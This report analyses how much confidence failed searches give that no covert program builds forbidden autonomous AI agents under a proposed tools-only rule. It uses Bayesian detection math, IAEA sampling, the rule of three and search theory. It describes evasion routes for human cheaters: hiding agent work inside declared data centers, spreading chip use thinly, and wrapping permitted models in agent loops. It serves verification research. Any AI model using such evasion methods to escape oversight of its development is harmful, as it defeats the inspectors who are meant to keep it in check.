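# Negative evidence and confidence that no covert AI agent program exists

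## What has to be shown, and why most of the evidence is negative

A tools-only rule is a law or international agreement that would let people build AI systems that carry out bounded tasks on request, but forbid them to build general systems that pursue goals on their own. No such rule is in force, though several researchers have proposed something close to one. Any government that signed one would eventually have to ask whether somebody was building the forbidden systems in secret. A defector might supply a direct answer. Far more often, the body checking compliance would have only negative evidence, meaning that it had looked for signs of a program, such as unexplained power use or chips missing from an inventory, and found none. People working on nuclear arms control have long had to judge how much confidence such evidence can support, but the problem is new in AI. The International Atomic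 Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons, has spent decades drawing formal conclusions from inspections that find nothing wrong.

### Tools, agents and a rule between them

In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. A tool does a bounded task on request and has no goals of its own. The line between them is not sharp. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has it, since it prefers winning to losing, while a model trained only to predict how human text continues does not. Intelligence covers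 knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues mainly fear that people will lose control of powerful AI. They argue that a system needs all three components to pose that danger, so removing any one should remove most of it.

Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which removes goal-directedness and minimizes affordances. Its world model generates theories that would explain a body of observations. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, given those theories. The inference machine only computes probabilities, and it keeps no state between questions in which a goal or plan could persist. Scientist AI is a research plan, but Bengio and colleagues add that technical measures alone cannot prevent misuse and that legislation and treaties are also needed.

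*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closer to an actual rule. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and he calls systems that avoid this combination and stay under human control "Tool AI". He proposes that governments cap the computation that goes into any model at 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and the speed at which a system runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on his estimate that roughly 1,000 of them provide 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Below the caps, developers would need licences that grow stricter with capability, and those who built systems combining all three traits would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault.

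Compute caps are attractive because inspectors can count computation, but a count of operations does not separate tools from agents. A model well under the cap may run as an agent, while one above it may only answer questions. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a somewhat blunt tool, unlikely to keep out dangerous general systems unless governments set it quite low. Both proposals also allow some agents. A driverless car acts on its own, but Aguirre accepts it because it is narrow, as do Bengio and colleagues if it has safeguards. A tools-only rule would therefore forbid a combination of properties, and inspectors would need to know the boundary of that combination to know what to look for.

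Aguirre concedes that the proposals would delay cures for diseases. He thinks the loss is smaller than it looks, because narrow systems and systems that only answer questions can deliver most of what people want from AI. Companies and states may not agree. Bengio and colleagues describe commercial and military competition that pushes developers towards more autonomous systems, and the same competition would give a party to the agreement a motive to cheat.

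### What would count as a covert program

A covert program is an organized effort to build forbidden agents while hiding the work from the body that checks for them. A government might hide one from its treaty partners, or a company from its government. The term covers programs of very different sizes.

In a large covert program, a state would train agents from scratch in a secret data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and describes such work as industrial, with costs in the billions of dollars. The program would need a site, electricity, hardware and a workforce, and each of these could reveal it. A less conspicuous program could use a known data center, whose operator could declare that it was training a permitted model while also using some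 of the machines for an agent.

The smallest covert programs would need hardly any hardware beyond what the rule allows. Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn even their own non-agentic system into an agent. A user asks the model what an agent would do next to reach a certain goal. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the answer and includes the result in the next question. Repeating these steps makes the whole system behave as an agent, although nobody has altered the model. A small team that did this deliberately and kept it secret would be running a covert program. A user could also do it unintentionally, which would break the rule but wouldn't be a covert program, because nobody had organized or hidden anything.

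The difficulty of the conversion would depend on the models that the rule permits. Aguirre suspects that developers may struggle to build a very general and capable system that others could not easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with weak planning ability, or question-answering models that tend to avoid requests for action. If neither works well, every capable tool in circulation would need little further work to become an agent. Baker and colleagues mostly leave activity on this scale outside their scheme, because checking it would mean intruding on smaller computers, even consumer hardware. They acknowledge that this leaves a gap, since the most advanced models may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

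The statement "no covert program exists" contains several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. If nobody can find an unexplained data center in a country, the country is less likely to contain a secret training site. But that finding barely lowers the chance that five people there are running a covert program with a licensed model and some software of their own.

### Correctness and completeness

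Verification usually starts with declarations, in which the parties state what they have and what they do with it. The verifying body then checks them for correctness, meaning that what a party declared is true, and completeness, meaning that the party declared everything it should have.

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. Organizations would declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they run on them. Suppose a company declares one data center and six months spent there training a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. To check that the declaration is correct, inspectors would ask whether the machines really produced that model from the data and code the company named, and whether the model has the properties the rule requires, which under a tools-only rule means that it is a tool. To check that the declaration is complete, they would ask whether the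 same machines did anything else in those six months, and whether anyone in the country has an undeclared cluster. If every answer is satisfactory, no forbidden large-scale use can remain, except small breaches that add up to a large one. But a cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will pick the easiest, so Baker and colleagues rate a whole scheme as about as strong as its weakest check.

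Even correctness is hard to establish for agents. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party. An inspector with full access to a declared model might therefore be unable to establish from its inner workings that it has no goals. She would have to rely on tests of its behavior and records of how the company trained it. Still, she has a specific model to examine and a finite list of others to check.

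There is no such list for completeness. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the burden of proof becomes lopsided. A state can show that it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but it is harder to show that none of its people are working on forbidden systems. Even if the state opens its laboratories, publishes its laws and points to its prosecutions, a sceptic may still wonder whether there is a team that nobody mentioned.

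One discovery is enough to prove that a covert program exists, but proving that none exists means ruling out every building, every cluster and every group of capable people over the whole period in question. Each observation covers only one place at one time, so a warehouse that an inspector finds empty in March may be full of chips by June. Inspectors could prove the negative by checking everywhere at once, but every country is too large for that, and none would let them in everywhere.

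Inspectors can narrow the problem in two ways. They can search the declarations for gaps and contradictions, which may expose an omission and also makes omissions riskier to attempt. They can also use the fact that computing power is finite, and this method comes closest to turning a negative claim into a positive one. As a hypothetical example, if inspectors know that a country has bought 100,000 advanced chips and can trace 97,000 of them to permitted work, they can conclude without searching any warehouses that a hidden program is using at most 3,000 chips from that stock.

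It still has limits. Three thousand chips running for several months already count as large-scale in Baker and colleagues' sense. The ceiling also holds only if the country has no chips beyond those that inspectors know about, which is itself a negative claim. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of secret chip production and can bound it only roughly, on the grounds that money and people committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones. The small team with the permitted model might not show up in the accounts either, because its chips may be among the 97,000.

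The checking body would thus end up with some positive accounting and many searches that found nothing. Those searches are still evidence. Their weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of finding nothing if a covert program existed with the probability of finding nothing if it did not. Whatever the ratio, the searches cannot provide certainty. Baker and colleagues say the same of every check in their framework, and mention 90 percent as a degree of belief that a verifier might decide to accept.

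### Where matters stood in late 2026

For AI, all of this concerns the future, because no tools-only rule is in force for firms to evade by building agents in secret. Companies sell agents openly and compete to make them more autonomous. Aguirre noted in March 2025 that the industry had informally named that year "the year of the agent".

Existing agreements do not provide for a search for undeclared programs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures oversee the work of the companies that signed.

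A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) explains that the two presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a name for AI, so the title does not signal a plan to restrict especially powerful systems. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda before the November meeting in Shenzhen as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. He mentioned no inspections and no accounting of chips. An incident channel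 carries only what each side chooses to report, so it is a poor way to detect anything a side is hiding.

After the November meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The reported agreement covers only how armed forces use AI and doesn't restrict what companies or governments build. Around the same time, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, but it did not become law.

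Harack and colleagues judge that if states adopted rules today on what data centers compute, inspectors could not verify compliance until after about five years of serious effort. Nuclear arms control has had decades to refine its methods, as Baker and colleagues observe, whereas policymakers have paid intense attention to large-scale AI only since 2023. The IAEA's conclusions can be checked against what later came to light about the states concerned, but nobody has yet issued a comparable conclusion about AI agents.

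## What a missing signal is worth

A search that finds nothing should usually lower the probability that a covert program exists. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after an observation, gives the size of the change from three numbers. The prior is the probability someone assigns to the program's existence before the search. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the search would produce a signal if the program existed. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it would produce the same signal if the program did not exist.

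### Deriving the rule

Write H for the claim that a covert program exists and O for whatever the searchers observe. The philosopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, derives the theorem from the definition of conditional probability:

P(H|O) = P(O|H) × P(H) / P(O)

P(H|O) is the probability of the program given the observation, and P(O|H) is the probability of the observation given the program. The same formula holds for the claim that there is no program. Dividing one by the other removes P(O), which appears in both, and leaves

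P(H|O) / P(not H|O) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(O|H) / P(O|not H)]

The left side is the odds on a program after the observation. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before it and the second is the likelihood ratio. If the searchers see a signal, the likelihood ratio is d/f. If they see none, the relevant probabilities are 1 − d with a program and 1 − f without one, so silence has the likelihood ratio

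(1 − d) / (1 − f)

This is below 1 whenever d is greater than f, and multiplying the odds by a number below 1 reduces them.

In an invented case, the prior probability that a program exists is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The chance of a signal is 0.6 if a program exists (d) and 0.2 if none does (f). The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which lowers the odds to 1 to 18 and the probability to 5.3%. The ratio for a signal is 0.6/0.2, or 3, which raises the odds to 1 to 3 and the probability to 25%.

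Counting gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 countries have a covert program, the search produces a signal in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the 900 that have none. So 60 of the 240 countries with a signal have programs, and the search missed programs in 40 of the 760 countries without one.

### Why silence usually counts for less

In that example a signal triples the odds, while silence only halves them. In general, a signal multiplies the odds by d/f and silence divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − d). The signal has the larger effect if d(1 − d) exceeds f(1 − f), which, when d is greater than f, means that d + f is less than 1. Searches for hidden programs will often meet this condition, because the program is hard to see, which keeps d low, and inspectors prefer signals that innocent countries rarely produce, which keeps f low.

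When a search is very good, silence can shift the odds more than a signal would. If d were 0.95 and f were 0.2, silence would divide the odds by 16, while a signal would multiply them by less than 5.

As d falls towards zero, the absence of a signal becomes worthless as evidence, even if a signal would be as strong evidence as before. The invented figures below keep the likelihood ratio of a signal at 3 and the prior at 10%.

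| d | f | Ratio for a signal | Ratio for silence | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.996 | 10.0% |

In the last row, silence is almost certain whether or not there is a program, so the inspectors learn almost nothing from it. Eliminating false alarms would not help much. Suppose a search never gives a false alarm but has only a 5% chance of noticing a program. A signal would prove that a program exists, but silence would lower a prior of 10% only to 9.5%. A survey of power stations is roughly like this search when the program is a small team with a licensed model, though its d for a secret data center might be high.

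### When lawful work gives off the same signals

A tools-only rule would still let developers buy thousands of chips and run data centers day and night, because training a large tool requires both. Suppose that inspectors treat heavy power use as their signal of a covert program. In a country with a big AI industry, they might see it with probability 0.95 if there is a covert program and 0.9 if there is not (these numbers are also invented). Seeing it would then raise a prior of 10% to only 10.5%. Not seeing it would still halve the odds of a covert program, since 0.05/0.1 is 0.5, but inspectors would fail to see it in fewer than one such country in ten.

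They could choose a narrower signal, such as power use that no declared facility accounts for. That would lower f, perhaps to 0.1, but also d, because a program inside a declared data center draws power that the declaration already covers. If d fell to 0.4, silence would become common and have a ratio of 0.67, which would lower the 10% prior to 6.9%.

Inspectors can also investigate each signal and discard those with an innocent explanation. Suppose, in the case where d is 0.6 and f is 0.2, that follow-up correctly clears nine false alarms in ten, but that a good cover story also gets one real program in five cleared. For a signal that survives investigation, d is now 0.48 and f is 0.02. Such a signal multiplies the odds by 24 and raises a prior of 10% to 73%. The absence of a surviving signal multiplies the odds by 0.53, which is slightly worse than the 0.5 without follow-up. Investigation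 therefore makes accusations far more reliable, but it doesn't make finding nothing more reassuring. Raising d does more for that. Going from 0.6 to 0.9, with f still at 0.2 and no follow-up, would lower the posterior after no signal from 5.3% to 1.4%.

False alarms also accumulate as inspectors add signals. With ten independent signals, each with an f of 0.2, an innocent country would show two on average, and only about one in nine would show none. If d is 0.6 for each signal, two alarms and eight silences multiply the odds of a covert program by 0.035, so a record with two alarms can still be reassuring. This result depends heavily on the signals being independent. Moving a program into a declared data center might suppress most of the ten signals at once, and multiplying the ratios would then greatly overstate the evidence from the silences.

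### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. He believed that Japanese Americans on the coast included a fifth column, a hidden group that would help the enemy from within. According to the transcript, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, he acknowledged that the state had seen no sabotage since the war began. Many people found this reassuring, but Warren called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him, perhaps more than anything else, that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date.

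The committee's chairman suggested that saboteurs would be fools to reveal themselves early. Warren agreed, saying that scattered sabotage would have alerted the authorities and made a real fifth-column attack impossible. He did not discuss what he would have concluded if sabotage had occurred, but he would almost certainly have taken it as evidence of a fifth column, and he took its absence as evidence of one too.

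Under Bayes' theorem, a signal and its absence cannot both raise the probability of a hypothesis. If the signal raises it, the absence must lower it, because the prior is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the invented case with the prior of 10%, a signal has a 24% chance of appearing and would raise the probability to 25%, while silence has a 76% chance and would lower it to 5.3%. The weighted average is 10%. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences) applies the point to Warren. The absence of sabotage is more likely if there is no fifth column, even though a fifth column might well delay its sabotage.

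Warren's reasoning is partly right, as splitting the hypothesis in two shows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer gives 10% to a fifth column that acts at once, 10% to one that waits, and 80% to there being none. An active group would have had a one-in-five chance of doing nothing so far, while the other two possibilities guarantee quiet. After the quiet weeks, the probability of a waiting group rises from 10% to 10.9%, but that of an active group falls to 2.2%, so the probability of any fifth column drops from 20% to 13%. Warren could fairly have said that if there was a fifth column, it was probably one that was waiting, but he treated the silence as a reason to believe that it existed. Inspectors looking for covert AI programs could make the same mistake. If they find no secret data centers, small teams become a larger share of the remaining danger, but the total danger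 falls.

Silence is evidence for a covert program only if the signal is less likely with the program than without it, so that d is below f. A laboratory that normally publishes every month, for example, might stop when it begins secret work. Anyone who reasons this way must also accept that continued publication is mildly reassuring. Warren would have had to say that a wave of sabotage in January would have made a fifth column less likely. Observers can guard against this mistake by writing down d and f before they look, so that they can't reinterpret what they find.

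Warren handled other evidence in a similar way. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever reported subversive activity to them. None had, and he found this "almost unbelievable", since German and Italian residents did supply such information. But Japanese residents would also have reported nothing if they knew of no subversion. He also submitted maps showing Japanese-owned or occupied land close to airfields, factories and power lines. Being close to such sites was a signal with a high false-alarm rate. Warren granted in his written statement that many people lived where they did by coincidence. When a congressman asked whether buyers near aircraft factories might simply have been shrewd investors, he said it was possible but did not believe it explained every case.

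The government removed and detained 120,000 people without reviewing their cases individually. According to an official account on the National Park Service website, no American citizen of Japanese ancestry committed any documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth-column activity. Warren's inference would have been mistaken even if a saboteur had later turned up, because he misused the evidence he had in February.

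### The dispute over absence of evidence

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 quarrel among geologists about whether an ice sheet had once covered parts of England. One writer had asked why the glacier left no ridge of debris at its edge. Another replied with the slogan, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued from absence that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces in innumerable places. In the terms used here, Bell thought d was high for the sea.

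Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argues that the slogan is false if taken literally. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, explains Sober's argument and then offers a different interpretation. Sober's example is an expedition that digs for fossils intermediate between two living species, to test whether they share an ancestor. The argument rests on what Strevens calls the risk principle, that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to disconfirm it. If finding an intermediate fossil would support common ancestry, failing to find one must therefore count against it to some degree. The algebra is the same as before, since 1 − d is less than 1 − f whenever d is greater than f. Sober therefore reads the slogan as an exaggeration. Fossils are rare and expeditions miss most of them, so an empty dig is typically very weak evidence, and people find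 it harmless to call it none.

Sober's argument establishes that silence lowers the probability of a covert program, but little about how much, because nobody has measured d for such a program. If f is 0.1, d could be anywhere from just above 0.1 to nearly 1, so silence could leave a prior of 10% almost unchanged or bring it close to zero. His "typically" doesn't help narrow this range, because it reflects how seldom dead animals become fossils and how seldom anyone digs them up, not how well inspectors can find a program.

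Strevens thinks the slogan's defenders mean that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. He treats evidence as objective to the extent that people agree on the likelihood ratio. Everyone agrees that if an intermediate form never existed, nobody will find its fossil. If it did exist, the chance of missing it depends on where it lived, how its remains might have survived and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists disagree about all of these, so they get different values for d, and some will treat an empty dig as stronger evidence of absence than others do.

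The same problem would arise between two inspectors who agreed about their instruments. Suppose both think their collection would detect a new secret site with probability 0.9 and a program inside a declared data center with probability 0.1. The first thinks a cheat would build a new site three times in four, which makes d equal to 0.7. The second thinks a cheat would do so only one time in four, which makes d equal to 0.3. With f at 0.1 and a prior of 10%, the absence of a signal lowers the first inspector's probability of a covert program to 3.6% and the second's to 8.0%. Better sensors wouldn't resolve this difference, because the inspectors disagree about where the adversary would hide a program.

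The probability of a discovery also depends on d, but Strevens gives two reasons why uncertainty about d need not weaken the evidence from a discovery. First, if a find is impossible unless the hypothesis is true, f is zero, and everybody who sees the find will accept the hypothesis whatever they thought of d. An undeclared cluster running a forbidden agent would be such a find. The second reason applies to less decisive evidence, such as an unexplained data center. If such a site is equally easy to find whether it houses agents or an undeclared bank, the chance of finding it appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels. Inspectors then need only ask how much likelier the site is to exist if there is a covert program. The chance of detection doesn't cancel in this way when inspectors find nothing. But the assumption of equal visibility, which Strevens considers roughly right for fossils,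 is doubtful here, because people running a forbidden program have more reason to hide the building.

Strevens says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and he admits an extreme consequence, which is that fruitless searching would not count as scientific evidence against something's existence unless the searchers had explored every possible place. He suspects that this goes a little too far. It certainly would for a treaty, since no inspectorate will explore every place. His worry is still serious for treaty partners, who start out distrusting each other and will not accept a conclusion that rests on one side's guess about d.

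Stephens gives a general defense of drawing inferences from absent evidence, subject to three conditions. First, the observer must not already be certain that the thing exists. A government certain that its rival is cheating will learn nothing from silence. Second, the signal must be more likely if the hypothesis is true, so that d exceeds f. Third, the observer must take account of everything else she knows. In Stephens's example, she looks for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin while staying with a friend who always covers them up. Clean snow is then no evidence that the bears stayed away. Someone running a covert program may also deliberately hide the signs of it, which can considerably change the value of silence as evidence.

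He adds that somebody must have looked. Without a search, the chance of seeing a signal is about zero whether or not a program exists, so the ratio is 1. Strevens similarly excludes an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the site. An inspector who is refused entry to a building, or an analyst whose satellite pictures show only cloud, has no negative evidence to report.

Stephens attributes some of the slogan's appeal to statistical testing. A drug trial that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo doesn't show that the drug is useless, because the trial may have been too small to detect one. Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real difference its power, and d is the equivalent for a search for a covert program. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, used the slogan in 2002 about inspectors who had found no banned weapons in Iraq. Stephens replies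 that if weapons made suspicious findings more likely, the lack of such findings was evidence against weapons, whatever one's prior. He concedes that this argument doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

A Bayesian who has never measured d can still calculate by averaging over its possible values. Suppose she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely and there are no false alarms. Her average d is 0.5, so one silent search halves the odds that the program exists. Ten silent searches by the same method lower the odds by less than ten halvings would, because each silence is also a reason to suspect that the method cannot detect the program. Averaging (1 − d)¹⁰ over the possible values gives 1/11, which lowers a prior of 10% to 1.0%. If she had known that d was 0.5 and that the searches were independent, the posterior would have been 0.01%. Repeating the search is therefore a poor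 substitute for measuring d. Her answer also depends on the assumption that all values of d were equally likely, which Strevens could fairly call subjective.

Another risk is counting the absence of good arguments against only one hypothesis. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis can lower its probability, assuming that more such arguments would exist if it were true and that having more of them would make one easier to find. They warn that failing to find a good argument for the opposite hypothesis can lower its probability in the same way. A full account of a country's chips, for example, would support the claim that it has no covert program. If inspectors have found no sign of a program but have also failed to complete that account, they should weigh both failures.

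Brewer thinks that scientists are sometimes right to argue from absence even when d is low. Certain rocks that seem to form only when the Earth's plates move are almost entirely missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Some geologists conclude that plates were not moving then, even though rocks that old have had ample time to disappear. Brewer defends them because their conclusion forces everyone to ask whether the missing rocks would have survived, which can lead to new research. Inspectors could use silence the same way, by asking how they might have missed a program in each region where they found no signal. That would justify a working assumption and further investigation, but it gives no reason to tell a treaty partner that a program is improbable.

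The partners may not need to agree on an exact d. The ratio for silence falls as d rises and increases with f, so a minimum for d and a maximum for f are enough to cap it. If the most sceptical party accepts that d is at least 0.5 and f is at most 0.1, it must accept that the ratio is at most 0.56 and that a prior of 10% should fall to 5.8% or lower. To persuade such a party, inspectors would have to show where they looked, for how long, and what they would have noticed there.

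## From collection coverage to a probability of detection

How high d has to be depends on how suspicious the inspectors are before they look and how low they want the probability of a program to be afterwards. If there are no false alarms, silence multiplies the odds on a program by 1 − d, so the value they need is

d = 1 − (target odds / starting odds)

Going from 10% to 5% means going from odds of 1:9 to 1:19, which requires a d of 0.53. The table gives d for other starting points and targets.

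| Prior | d needed to reach 5% | d needed to reach 1% | d needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.991 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

If a search that would find about half of all programs finds nothing, a 10% suspicion falls by about half. Lowering it to 1% takes a search that would find about nine in ten programs, and a government that starts at 30% needs one that would find 98 in a hundred to reach the same level. False alarms hardly change these figures. With a false-alarm probability f of 0.1, going from 10% to 1% takes a detection probability d of 0.92 instead of 0.91.

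Which column to aim for is a separate choice, and veterinary scientists face a similar one when a country claims to be free of an animal disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to choose. The probability of having missed an infection is multiplied by what the miss would cost, the cost of surveillance is added, and the amount of surveillance is set to make the total as small as possible. For covert AI programs, the cost of a miss would be disputed, because people disagree about how dangerous the agents would be.

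Coverage is the share of a program's possible locations, activities and times that collection monitors. If a program has a single site that is equally likely to be anywhere in the country, the probability of detection, d, is coverage multiplied by the chance that inspectors recognize a program when they look at it. Inspectors who recognize 95% of the programs they look at would have to watch 96% of the country to reach a d of 0.91. A program that needs several sites is much easier to detect, since finding any one of them exposes it.

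### Sampling from a list

Nuclear inspectors routinely use this advantage. IAEA experts judge their checks on nuclear inventories mainly by detection probability, according to *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021). They usually define it as the chance of finding at least one defective item if someone has diverted a fixed amount of material called a significant quantity.

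Suppose that a list contains N sites, k of them break the rule, and inspectors visit n chosen at random. Each violating site escapes a visit with probability 1 − n/N, so all k escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. If the inspectors will accept a chance b of missing every violation, they can set the two equal and solve for n:

n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/k))

With 200 sites, 4 violations and an accepted 10% chance of missing them all, the formula gives 88 visits. With only one violation, it gives 180, because inspectors must visit 90% of the sites to have a 90% chance of including a particular one.

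The formula is approximate because each visit to a site without a violation slightly raises the chance that the next site has one. With 4 violations, an exact calculation gives 87 visits. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the two methods for all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards and found that the exact one never saves more than three samples.

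The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives a larger example. A fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium in each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. Someone who empties whole items must empty 75, so inspectors need to check only 470, or about 4% of the stock. Someone who takes only a fifth of the uranium from each item, hoping that a crude instrument will not detect the loss, must tamper with 375 items. Inspectors whose instrument can detect a missing fifth then need to check only 96.

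The same trade-off would apply to chips. Suppose a cheat needs 4,000 chips and can draw on 200 declared data centers, each with 1,000. If he takes over four centers completely, inspectors need the 88 visits for a 90% chance of detection. If he borrows 100 chips from each of 40 centers, 12 visits give the same chance, provided that an inspector can tell when a tenth of a center's chips are doing something undeclared. If she can't, spreading the work out would hide it very well.

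A visit detects a violation only if the inspector recognizes it. If an inspector at a violating site recognizes the violation only half the time, 88 visits in the case with 4 violations give a d of about 0.63 instead of 0.9. With a single violation, even visiting all 200 sites would give a d of only 0.5.

A cheat might also spread a violation over several kinds of facility. The IAEA manual shows that this does not improve his chance of escape if inspectors have sized the sample for each kind as though all the missing material came from there. Someone who takes a share s of the total from one kind of facility escapes detection there with probability b^s. Because the probabilities multiply and the shares add up to 1, his overall chance of escape is b, the same as if he had taken everything from one kind. In one of the manual's examples, the 1,500 kg comes from five kinds of stock. The inspectors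 would have a 30% to 85% chance of missing the loss in any one of them, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five.

The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the diverter picks the plan that is hardest to detect and the inspectors pick their samples in response. The sample sizes are almost the same (479 instead of 470 for the stock of 12,000 items). The inspectors therefore lose little if the diverter knows how many items they will check, as long as he can't predict which ones.

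All of this assumes that a covert program would be at a listed site. Krieger and Burr describe the IAEA's formula as a way to verify items that an operator has declared. If the program is at an undeclared 201st site, d is zero no matter how many of the 200 listed sites the inspectors visit. If a cheat is as likely to work off the list as on it, a sample that would catch 90% of violations on the list has an overall d of only 0.45, and finding nothing would lower a prior of 10% only to 5.8%.

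### The rule of three

When the list of sites is very long, its length has almost no effect on the calculation. If a fraction p of all sites break the rule, the probability that n random inspections all miss them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it lets anyone who has examined n cases and found nothing say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than 15% of pages have one. After 200 clean pages the limit falls to 1.5%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons with more than 30 cases, for complications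 they had not yet seen. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations can't rule out a death rate of up to 3%.

The rule gives an upper limit on a rate, and does not show that the rate is zero. In a country with 10,000 computing sites, 300 clean inspections would still be consistent with about 100 violating sites. A reader commenting on another of Cook's posts made this objection using the example of someone who draws 1,000 marbles from a box of a million and finds no black ones. If the box held exactly one black marble, this result would have a probability of 0.999, so the draw barely distinguishes one black marble from none. Cook replied that the rule only supports the conclusion that fewer than about 3,000 of the marbles are black. Both were right. A regulator could use the rule of three to assess whether licensed companies generally keep to a tools-only rule, but it would do little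 to show whether a single covert program exists.

Even as a statement about rates, it assumes that the inspectors chose their cases at random and would have recognized every violation. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Cook mentions that the first planets astronomers found around other stars were all huge. Nobody concluded that small planets were rare, because the instruments could detect only large ones. A survey that can detect only large data centers provides just as little evidence about small ones.

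The rule also ignores what the inspectors knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this knowledge is especially valuable when inspections find nothing, because priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 300 clean inspections, for example, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. The paper adds that deliberately cautious limits may lead to poor decisions later. An inspectorate that took its 1% limit as a best estimate would expect 100 violating sites in the country and might budget for them.

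### Searching without a list

Inspectors looking for an undeclared site have to search a territory instead of checking a list of known sites. The mathematics for such searches came out of the Second World War. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) traces it to a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to find enemy submarines, and to the papers that Koopman published from 1946 on.

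Koopman's random-search formula starts from an aircraft flying over an area A. It notices a target anywhere within a strip of width W, and the total length of its track is L. The strip has an area of WL, and the ratio C = WL/A says how many times over the aircraft could have covered the territory if it never looked at the same ground twice. But suppose that it wanders at random. Each short stretch of track, of length l, then has a chance Wl/A of passing over the target, independently of the stretches before it. The probability of missing on every stretch is the product of many numbers slightly below 1, and as the stretches get shorter this product approaches e^(−C). So

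d = 1 − e^(−C)

An aircraft that sees a strip 2 km wide and flies 5,000 km over a territory of 10,000 square km has a C of 1. Perfectly parallel lanes would cover the whole territory, but random flight gives a d of 0.63, because the aircraft passes over some places two or three times and never reaches others. Doubling the distance raises d to 0.86. Lowering a 10% prior to 1% requires a d of 0.91, or about 12,000 km of flying. Each equal increase in d takes more flying than the last, because more of the flight passes over ground the aircraft has already covered. Analysts who read customs records or satellite images in no particular order would face the same diminishing returns.

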